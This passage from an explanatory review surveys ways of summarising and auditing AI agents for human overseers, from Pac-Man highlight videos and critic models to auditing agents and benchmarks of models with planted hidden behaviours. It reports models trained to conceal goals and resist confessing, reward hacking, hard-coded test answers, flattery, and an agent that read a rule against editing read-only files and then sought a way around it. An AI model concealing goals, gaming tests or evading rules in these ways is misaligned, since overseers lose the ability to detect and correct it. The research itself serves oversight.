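2. Once it has $k$, it keeps a new situation only if its importance exceeds the lowest among the clips, and drops that lowest clip.
3. It adds context, so that each clip has 40 steps, 10 of which follow the important one.
4. It waits 50 steps before considering another situation, so that clips don't overlap.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and the agent meets four situations in this order, with made-up values:

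| Situation | Best move | Worst move | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Ghost close behind | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Power pill within reach | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| Ghost at a junction | 92 | 7 | 85 |

The first two situations fill the video. The power pill then replaces the corridor, and the second ghost replaces the power pill. The viewer sees two escapes from ghosts and learns nothing about how the agent uses power pills.

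A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar clip it already has. The second ghost, which scores 85, therefore replaces the first ghost, which scores 80, and the power pill stays in the set.

Amir and Amir tested the videos with three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points. Participants watched five clips of each of two agents and chose which agent would play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice.

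In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, the 400-game and 2,000-game agents.

Participants' odds of picking the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play. The first clips were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on. An engineer who starts reading at the top of an AI's overnight log could misjudge the AI in a similar way.

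In the second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with the basic version as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the diverse version. The diverse version clearly beat the basic one only when participants compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. Participants often mentioned that the diverse version's video showed a ghost catching the weaker agent.

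Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short video may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

These experiments are good evidence that selection can help people judge an agent's overall skill, but weaker evidence that it helps them find rare faults.

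Like the critical-states method, HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimates of how good each move is. If a badly trained agent has a ghost right behind it but values its best move at 52 and its worst at 50, the gap is only 2, so the selector skips a moment that would show the agent's weakness. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. They also note that the measure works badly when agents have many possible moves. A car on a mountain road could always steer off the edge, so every moment of an uneventful drive would count as important.

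### Matching the selection to how people generalise

A viewer who has seen five clips has to guess what the agent does the rest of the time. A selector's assumptions about how people make such guesses are its user model. HIGHLIGHTS has no explicit user model, but Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, put one at the centre of the selection problem:

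$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T,M),\ \pi^{*}\big)\quad \text{subject to } |T|=k$$

- $T$ is the set of $k$ examples that the selector shows.
- $M$ is the user model.
- $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the behaviour that a person who reasons as in $M$ would expect after seeing $T$.
- $\pi^{*}$ is the agent's real behaviour.
- $\rho$ measures how similar the expected and real behaviour are.

The study compared two models of how users predict an agent's behavior. Under imitation, people expect the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. Under goal inference, they infer the agent's goal and then predict how it would achieve it.

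In simulations, a computer program took the person's place, and it nearly always predicted the agent best when the selector had correctly assumed how the program reasoned. Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people for two tasks. In one, an agent used blood measurements to choose drugs for simulated HIV patients. In the other, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, with a different reward for each colour. Participants studied the examples and predicted the agent's action in nine new situations.

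| Correct predictions | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reader, matching selection | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Simulated reader, mismatched selection | 33% | 11–22% |
| People, selection for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| People, selection for goal inference | 33% | 37% |
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described reasoning by imitation and one described inferring a goal. The selection designed for imitation matched how most of them reasoned, and it raised participants' accuracy by 12 points. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation. The remaining descriptions were too vague to classify. Neither selection helped more than the other in this task, even among participants who inferred a goal.

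People also used information that neither user model included. Some thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour. This may help explain why people did much worse than the simulated readers with matching selections. A selector that performs well with a simulated engineer could therefore be much less useful to a real one. The prediction test is a sensible way to check this. A company could ask its engineers to predict what the agent did in a few sessions they haven't read.

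### Pointing within clips and comparing agents

Selectors could also mark what matters inside each clip with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's move. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested clip selection and saliency maps as separate factors with 133 people. Each participant saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or randomly sampled ones, with or without saliency maps.

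Of the three Pac-Man agents in this study, one played for points, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third had an extra penalty for being eaten. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose the better player from each pair.

Choosing the clips well had a larger effect than adding saliency maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips identified the important objects significantly better, and those without saliency maps also chose the better player significantly more often than people with plain random clips. The maps produced no significant improvement. They may have helped people describe strategies, but only alongside well-chosen clips, and may have helped people with random clips compare agents. Most participants never mentioned using the maps. One participant didn't know whether an agent that looked around the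 board was better or worse than one that focused on a small area.

To help people choose between two agents, Amitai and Amir (2022) proposed showing them situations in which the agents disagree about what to do. Their selector favours disagreements that lead to very different outcomes. Participants did better with these clips than with a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. This makes sense, because separate videos may show one agent fleeing a ghost and the other eating dots, which makes the agents hard to compare. A company could use the same method to compare its current coding agent with a proposed replacement, but the method would not reveal a bad habit that both agents share.

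### Recognising what an agent is trying to do

Overseers often need to know an agent's goal as well as its skill. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat power pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify the goal from one of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

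| What participants saw | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Description of the agent's next move | 28.7% |

Of the four, only the video gave reliably better results than guessing. Even with the video, people recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life in only 45% of answers, and in most of the other answers they took it for an agent with a reasonable goal. The reward chart did slightly better for this agent, at 50.5%, because this was the only agent whose expected rewards were negative.

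With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the features the network uses and those people expect it to use. Participants were often overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found each kind of explanation to use. With descriptions of the next move, more confident answers were less accurate.

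### Written summaries

Language models can replace the clips with a written account. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) presents SySLLM, which converts an agent's observations and moves into text and prompts a language model to summarise the agent's strategy. For agents that had to find a key and unlock a door, SySLLM gave the model records of 50 attempts, far more than most people would watch.

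SySLLM's summaries were fairly accurate. Experts in training such agents watched two-minute videos and wrote their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts judged 84% of SySLLM's points correct, counting partial matches as half. One summary included the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls, which none of the experts had observed.

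Admoni and colleagues then compared SySLLM's written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of 20 clips. They recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192. After watching an agent at length, 75.5% preferred the written summary. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents, they did about equally well with either type of summary. For one of the three agents, the written summary made them more confident without making them significantly more accurate.

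Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent took turns that seemed odd. That is a doubtful advantage for oversight, because people who have only watched an agent can't tell whether a plausible reason is the real one. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each claim, which would at least let the overseer check whether the behaviour occurred.

### People reviewing language-model agents

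People miss errors in the long records that language-model agents produce, even though these are in ordinary words and seem easier to judge than a maze. In each of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology firm worked with a web-browsing agent. One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

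The second study compared three ways of condensing the record:

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary covered different tasks, which may explain some of the variation. Participants' comments suggest another cause. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but can hide a mistake in one of its steps.

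In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record in a new display. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from two in 24 right answers to none. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the original (3.6).

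The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's account of its own work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. A real selector that relied on the target's reports would pass on the same errors.

Other recent studies also find it easier to improve the experience of reviewing than its results. *DiLLS* (2026) summarises the behaviour of several cooperating agents at three levels. In a test with 12 developers, it reduced mental effort and helped them identify failures more confidently and comprehensively. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) found that people rated explanations built from a structured analysis of an agent's record higher than those from a language model simply asked to explain it. Ratings don't show whether readers would catch an error, and the paper notes that an explanation can faithfully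 reflect a flawed analysis.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected users' ability to correct those actions.

### Critics that state the flaw

A critic helps an overseer recognise a flaw by stating what is wrong with a piece of work. In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. Reviewers either worked alone or saw up to eight criticisms, which the model had ranked by predicted helpfulness. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that their human author had planted.

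With the critic's help, reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, up from 27%. The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for reviewers working alone. Although the share of valid criticisms barely changed, assisted reviewers made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and, judging by these percentages, invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

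Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state the flaws it detects. They had the model write two answers to a question and compared three ways of picking one:

- $G$ is the average quality when the pick is random.
- $D$ is the quality when the model picks the answer it rates less likely to be flawed.
- $C$ is the quality when the model criticises both answers and a person picks the one with the less serious valid criticism.

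The gap between a model's ability to spot flaws and its ability to state them is $D - C$. Suppose a random pick is flawless 30% of the time, the pick the model rates highest 40%, and the pick based on its criticisms 36%. The model's ratings improve the choice by 10 points and its criticisms improve it by 6 points, so the gap is 4 points.

The gap was positive for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. As models became more capable, the gap for summaries stayed about the same. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI interpreted the result as evidence that models know of some problems they can't or don't express. The paper also raises a less worrying possibility, that a model might recognise the writing style of a careless author and rate the answer as flawed without finding a particular flaw.

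In either case, a selector can correctly flag a session without being able to explain why. It could send the session to the engineer anyway, but an engineer with seven minutes and no explanation might miss the problem.

OpenAI's next study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), used computer programs instead of summaries. The researchers trained a critic, CriticGPT, on code in which paid programmers had hidden bugs. The programmers checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least some of the time. CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

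The critic also reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A higher $\lambda$ produces longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting was best for training. For an overseer, the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and so does the value of information.

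Reviewers working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. A human partner is therefore useful for filtering out false alarms, but probably a weak safeguard against bugs that CriticGPT misses.

In one test, the critic came close to selecting cases for review. It examined answers, mostly not about code, that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers working without critiques gave ratings that low to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison can't separate the effect of choosing which answers got a second review from the effect of showing the reviewer a critique.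 However, prioritizing answers with highly scored critiques further increased the chance of finding a problem and reduced false alarms, which suggests that the choice of cases contributed.

Both OpenAI studies used short pieces of work and models that are now old. Newer critics can raise very few false alarms, but their standards are easy to shift. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested five recent Claude models as reviewers, with and without notes in memory from earlier, harmless interactions. Without notes, each model wrongly reported flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With notes about rigour, Claude Fable 5 wrongly reported flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments and Claude Sonnet 5 in 64.5%.

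Notes about empathy had the opposite effect and made the models more lenient towards the user's errors. Fable 5 missed 24.2% of fallacies, up from 18.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 21.8% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 15.6%. A selector that remembers months of work with one engineer could become stricter or more lenient. The engineer would soon notice many false alarms, but could not easily tell that the selector had become more lenient.

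## Experiments in which AI systems search a model's internals and behaviour

A critic reviews work it is given, but a selector looking for an unnoticed fault in a large language model has to search either the network's components or the situations that might trigger the fault. Researchers test such searches mainly by planting faults in models and counting how many the selector finds.

### Narrowing millions of components to a few

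If an overseer has a description of what activates each component, they can look up, for instance, every neuron that responds to talk of software tests. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, produced such descriptions for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. They work at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Their method has four steps:

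1. Run the model on a large collection of chats and web text, and save the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly.
2. Give 10 to 20 of these excerpts to a language model, the describer, which writes 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Give each description to another model, the simulator, which predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to excerpts that the describer hasn't seen.
4. Keep the description that leads to the best predictions.

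The score of a description $h$ is a correlation:

$$r(h)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\sigma(d\mid h),\ \phi(d)\big)$$

Here $\phi(d)$ is the neuron's real activity on text $d$, and $\sigma(d\mid h)$ is the activity the simulator predicts from the description. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the description is useless for prediction. For one neuron, a description about technical and official terms scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

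A human expert described 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same excerpts, and could revise each description to raise its score. The expert's descriptions averaged 0.55 and the automatic ones 0.61. The simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, which may have favoured them, but they also scored higher when a general model was the simulator (0.38 against 0.34). The expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron, so describing the whole model would have taken one person about 14 working years. The automatic descriptions cost about $21,000.

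Choi and colleagues then gave an 8-billion-parameter model further training (fine-tuning) on the best descriptions of 8,000 neurons. It outscored GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by a small margin, even after they had fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for the same job. So the model that writes the descriptions doesn't have to be a leading one, which matters if developers want to run it on every new system. In his 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt reported using the descriptions to study why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11.

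A poor description can still get a high score. EleutherAI, another research group, gives the example of a component that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "the word 'stop'", the simulator will predict activity at every "stop" and can still score well. Choi and colleagues added five random excerpts to each test to penalise broad descriptions, but the other 20 excerpts activated the neuron strongly. Some of the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity, which the descriptions may not cover. *NeuronScope* (2026) adds that a single description of a neuron tends to be vague and general, because many neurons respond to several patterns.

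The score also measures only what a neuron responds to, not how the neuron affects the model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tests descriptions by changing a component's activity and observing the effect. This method explained some components that other scores had missed.

Descriptions alone leave an overseer with hundreds of thousands of entries. Attribution narrows them down by tracing one particular output back to the components that contributed most. A simple version gives component $i$ the credit

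$$c_i \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the component's activity and $y$ is the model's preference for one output over another. Suppose a model is completing "The keys to the cabinet", and one neuron has an activity of 3. If raising that activity by 1 would raise the preference for "are" over "is" by 0.2, the neuron's credit is about 0.6. The selector ranks neurons by credit and shows the overseer the top few, with their descriptions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by changing their activity.

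Attribution needs an output to start from, so it can explain a known fault but not discover an unknown one. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation, because the search can start with the components that changed most. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an agent used this comparison to identify the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than it could by questioning the model. The comparison requires an earlier version of the model that the overseer has reason to trust, which may not exist if the fault arose in the original training.

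### Debaters that inspect each other

A selector that searches internals could also take part in a debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) outlines a debate in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Each debater can question earlier versions of its opponent and inspect their internals. A debater wins by showing the judge evidence that its opponent is reasoning deceptively or planning something catastrophic. The judge does not have to search either network and examines only the parts that the debaters have a strong incentive to expose or explain.

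Hubinger doubts that developers could easily train debaters to do this. A debater has to learn how to inspect another model, that inspection can win debates, and which bad behaviour to look for. It can't learn to catch deception without examples, and producing examples means building deceptive models, which the developers want to avoid. The rules of debate also require the second debater to defend an answer it considers less likely to be right, so the developers can't simply forbid all deception.

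Researchers have since deliberately built models with hidden faults, which eases the shortage of examples, but the judge would still have to decide what a component means. Choi and colleagues found neurons with "bible" descriptions that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, so a debater could cite a neuron's sinister description as evidence against a harmless opponent. The opponent could reply by showing harmless text that activates the same neuron.

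### How much the inspected parts explain

Showing an overseer a few components is useful only if those components account for most of the model's behaviour. A serious objection is that in neural networks they often don't. Many parts of a network connect weakly to many others, and these weak connections matter for its performance. A few large flows of information account for much of the network's behaviour, and smaller and smaller adjustments contribute the rest. People can hope to understand the large flows, so an audit of internals will tend to find the biggest and most obvious faults, with no guarantee about the rest.

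Recent measurements partly address this objection. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons that work together and also reports behaviours that depend on few neurons.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures how closely a language model's predictions can be reproduced with most of its neurons switched off. The model was built so that few neurons are active at once. For a prompt about a hungry character, 11 neurons nearly reproduced the full model's prediction of the word "eat", with a faithfulness score of 0.95, where 1 is a complete match. Of 15 further examples, 14 reached the same score with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

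These are good results for the behaviours tested, but the researchers chose behaviours with an obvious right answer, and the second model was designed to be sparse. A score of 0.95 on one prompt is also weak evidence about prompts nobody tried, such as a rare one that makes a coding agent leak customer records.

A selector can use a model's internals without explaining the whole network, which avoids much of the difficulty. It can treat an unusual component as a lead and then test the model's behaviour to see whether the lead was right. However, it can still miss a fault that leaves no readable trace in the internals.

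### What an auditing agent does

Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, is a widely used auditing agent. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) describes how it divides the work between models. A person writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the target cheats on impossible coding tasks". The auditor, a language model, turns this into a scenario and simulates everything in it except the target, including the user, the files and the results of each command. It adapts as the target responds. A separate judge model then scores the conversation for the behaviour, and the highest-scoring conversations go into the report with a summary.

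For the engineer with 10,000 overnight sessions, this would mean inspecting new sessions as well as old ones. The agent could set up a hundred failing tests and record how often the target rewrote them. It can therefore create new evidence, which the overseers in *Looks Fine to Me* needed and never obtained. But the agent also decides which situations to create, which limits what the report can contain.

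### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Anthropic tested human auditors on a model trained to conceal a goal. The goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams found the goal.

The game is hard to repeat with people because anyone who has played it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore gave it to an AI investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the investigator won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

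Pooling helps because different runs follow different leads. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time, but an overseer who received all ten reports would still have to work out which to believe. Winning depended on access to interpretability tools and a search of the training data. The researchers had used this game while developing the investigator, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

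Anthropic built two other agents for the same project. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel without being told what to look for. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the missed behaviours included two of the more dangerous ones, deliberately poor research work and hard-coded answers to software tests.

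### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, because a single game can't show which tools work in general. One model flatters every user. Another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic but behaves normally with everyone else. Others invent citations, subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions or hard-code the answers to impossible programming tests.

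They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Training by demonstration used 3,000 chats that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Training by documents used 40,000 invented reports describing the behaviour. They then applied two kinds of secrecy training separately to each version, which produced 56 models. The milder kind used examples of answers that didn't admit to the behaviour, and the stricter kind also penalised answers that did.

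Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stricter kind of secrecy training reduced confessions from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in models trained by demonstration.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if a model acting as judge decided that any of them matched the planted behaviour. This is a generous standard, since an overseer would receive nine wrong guesses with each right one. The auditor examined every model 16 times with each set-up, with these overall results:

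| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Text completion, run in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, run in batches | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, run in batches | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Any of these three without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's 50 highest-scored conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. When writing the user's side, the model produces the user's next message instead of its own reply. With a forced opening, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. All these tools can bypass training that applies only when the model speaks as an assistant. In the batch versions, an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the responses.

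The batches made the difference because the auditor used the plain tools badly. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could force the target's opening words, it often chose ones that the target would probably have produced anyway.

Tools that read or change internals did less well. Besides steering, these included sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many simpler features, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Some helped a lot in particular cases. One target, trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs with features from a sparse autoencoder, several of which related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle,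 slightly fewer than the 15 with batches of forced openings.

The auditor's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the target as on which tool it used. Averaged over all set-ups, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with milder secrecy training. On models trained by demonstration with stricter secrecy training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points to what it achieved by chatting. Batch text completion succeeded on 86.6% of the easiest group, partly because raw text resembles the documents those models were trained on. A company that tested its auditor only on this group could badly overestimate how well it works.

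Sheshadri and colleagues describe a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool may produce good evidence but still fail to improve the audit. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. For a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, Petri's summaries described the behaviour directly, but the auditor mistook it for a habit of agreeing with the user.

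The Petri result is especially relevant to selectors. For each target, the researchers ran about 318 conversations and gave the auditor the 50 that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre. The auditor then did slightly worse than when it could only chat with the target. In the runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas it had taken from Petri. Most of Petri's standard scenarios involve sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours resemble that. The selected evidence helped the auditor find one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the auditor found another, a hidden concern for animal welfare, in 37 runs instead of 60. A human overseer who is given a confident selection might also stop looking elsewhere.

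A poor result in AuditBench may reflect how a tool was built more than the idea behind it. Honesty steering changes a model's activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. The original version often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed those false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the tool with new examples of honesty and a different way of applying the pattern. On models trained on documents, the auditor succeeded 83–91% of the time with the rebuilt tool, compared with 35–39% with the original. The test did not include the models trained on demonstrations, which are harder to audit.

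Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one add-on to produce the right description for each copy. An auditor using it succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in their tests, although the best figure from Sheshadri and colleagues is almost as high. With the add-on, a replica of the hidden-objective model described 16 of 52 related behaviours, compared with two without it. But the model never stated that it was trying to please reward models, so an overseer would have had to infer this from the behaviours it described.

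### The auditor's instructions and materials

An auditor's findings also depend on the information it is given beforehand. Slater and colleagues gave Petri auditors two kinds of extra material and measured how the judges' scores changed across four auditor-target pairs and three behaviours. One kind was the code of a real software project, which should make scenarios more realistic. The other was transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark.

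The effect was large for reward hacking, which here meant using a workaround to complete an impossible coding task. When Grok 4.5 audited a copy of itself, the same target averaged 4.8 on a ten-point scale without extra material, 1.3 when the auditor had the software project and 9.1 when it had the transcripts. The researchers found no consistent effect for the other two behaviours, giving in to a user's pressure and obeying harmful instructions.

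The auditor had received the transcripts together with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the abstract alone raised scores almost as much. The auditor had probably learned what kind of situation to set up, rather than the target's weaknesses. When the researchers described reward hacking in different terms, the transcripts no longer made a clear difference. It is less clear why the software project lowered scores. It may have limited the scenarios the auditor came up with, or the target may cheat less in realistic surroundings.

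An overseer therefore can't attribute a low score to the target alone. Two engineers could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent if one gave the auditor the company's code and the other gave it a paragraph about cheating. Running several auditors with different instructions would at least reveal the disagreement.

A target that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so realism matters. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) start with a real session between a programmer and a coding agent, cut it at a suitable point, and let the auditor play the programmer for up to three more exchanges. Judges read the whole record but score only what happens after the cut.

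Another model compared these audits with real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions, which were also real, 43% of the time, and scenarios built from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 audits of three recent models, no target said it was being tested, though five said they suspected it.

Lim and Neo looked for overeager behaviour, in which an agent goes further than its user asked:

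| Situation | How often the agents overstepped |
|---|---|
| A colleague's login is available after the user's own fails | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions, and the agent edits files | 6–31% |
| The file the agent needs to change is read-only | 87–94% |

The last figure is hard to interpret, because an agent could reasonably assume that a file was read-only by mistake. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written rule against changing such files. Two of the models stopped changing them completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it acknowledged the rule in its reasoning and then looked for a way around it. This is a good example of an audit finding decisive evidence, because an overseer would learn more from one session in which the agent had read the rule than from ninety ambiguous ones.

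### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers know which faults they planted in a model, so they can calculate what share of them an auditor finds. They can't do this for natural faults, because nobody has a complete list of them. Planted faults are therefore the best available way to compare auditing tools, and there is little reason to trust an auditor that misses obvious ones.

Success with planted faults is weaker evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activity. Shenoy and colleagues measured a related effect. Their add-on brought out two planted behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses when the behaviour was new to the model. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already present in the model on which they trained the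 add-on.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most from real users, and flags surprising responses. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused the response. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

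Karvonen and colleagues then asked another agent to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools that read activations than with the transcript alone, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted faults. The tools usually revealed both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the relevant outputs stated that one caused the other. Barez and colleagues also report that activation oracles have not clearly helped interpretability agents. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from searching for a fault, so these tools may still help suggest where to look.

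Some methods have found faults that researchers hadn't planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a suspect model but adjust only a fraction of the weights that fine-tuning would normally change. This brings out hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. The method exposed planted behaviours, as well as natural ones in models of 27 to 35 billion parameters, but Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several behaviours that the company described when it released Claude 4, including a tendency for some conversations to drift into spiritual bliss.

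### How often a person checked

In most of these experiments, models checked the work of other models. A language model judged whether the guesses in AuditBench were right, and a panel of three models scored the audits by Slater and colleagues. CHIVE's labels have a firmer basis because they come from rerunning the target model and counting how often the behaviour appears, but models still chose the behaviours and filtered the cases.

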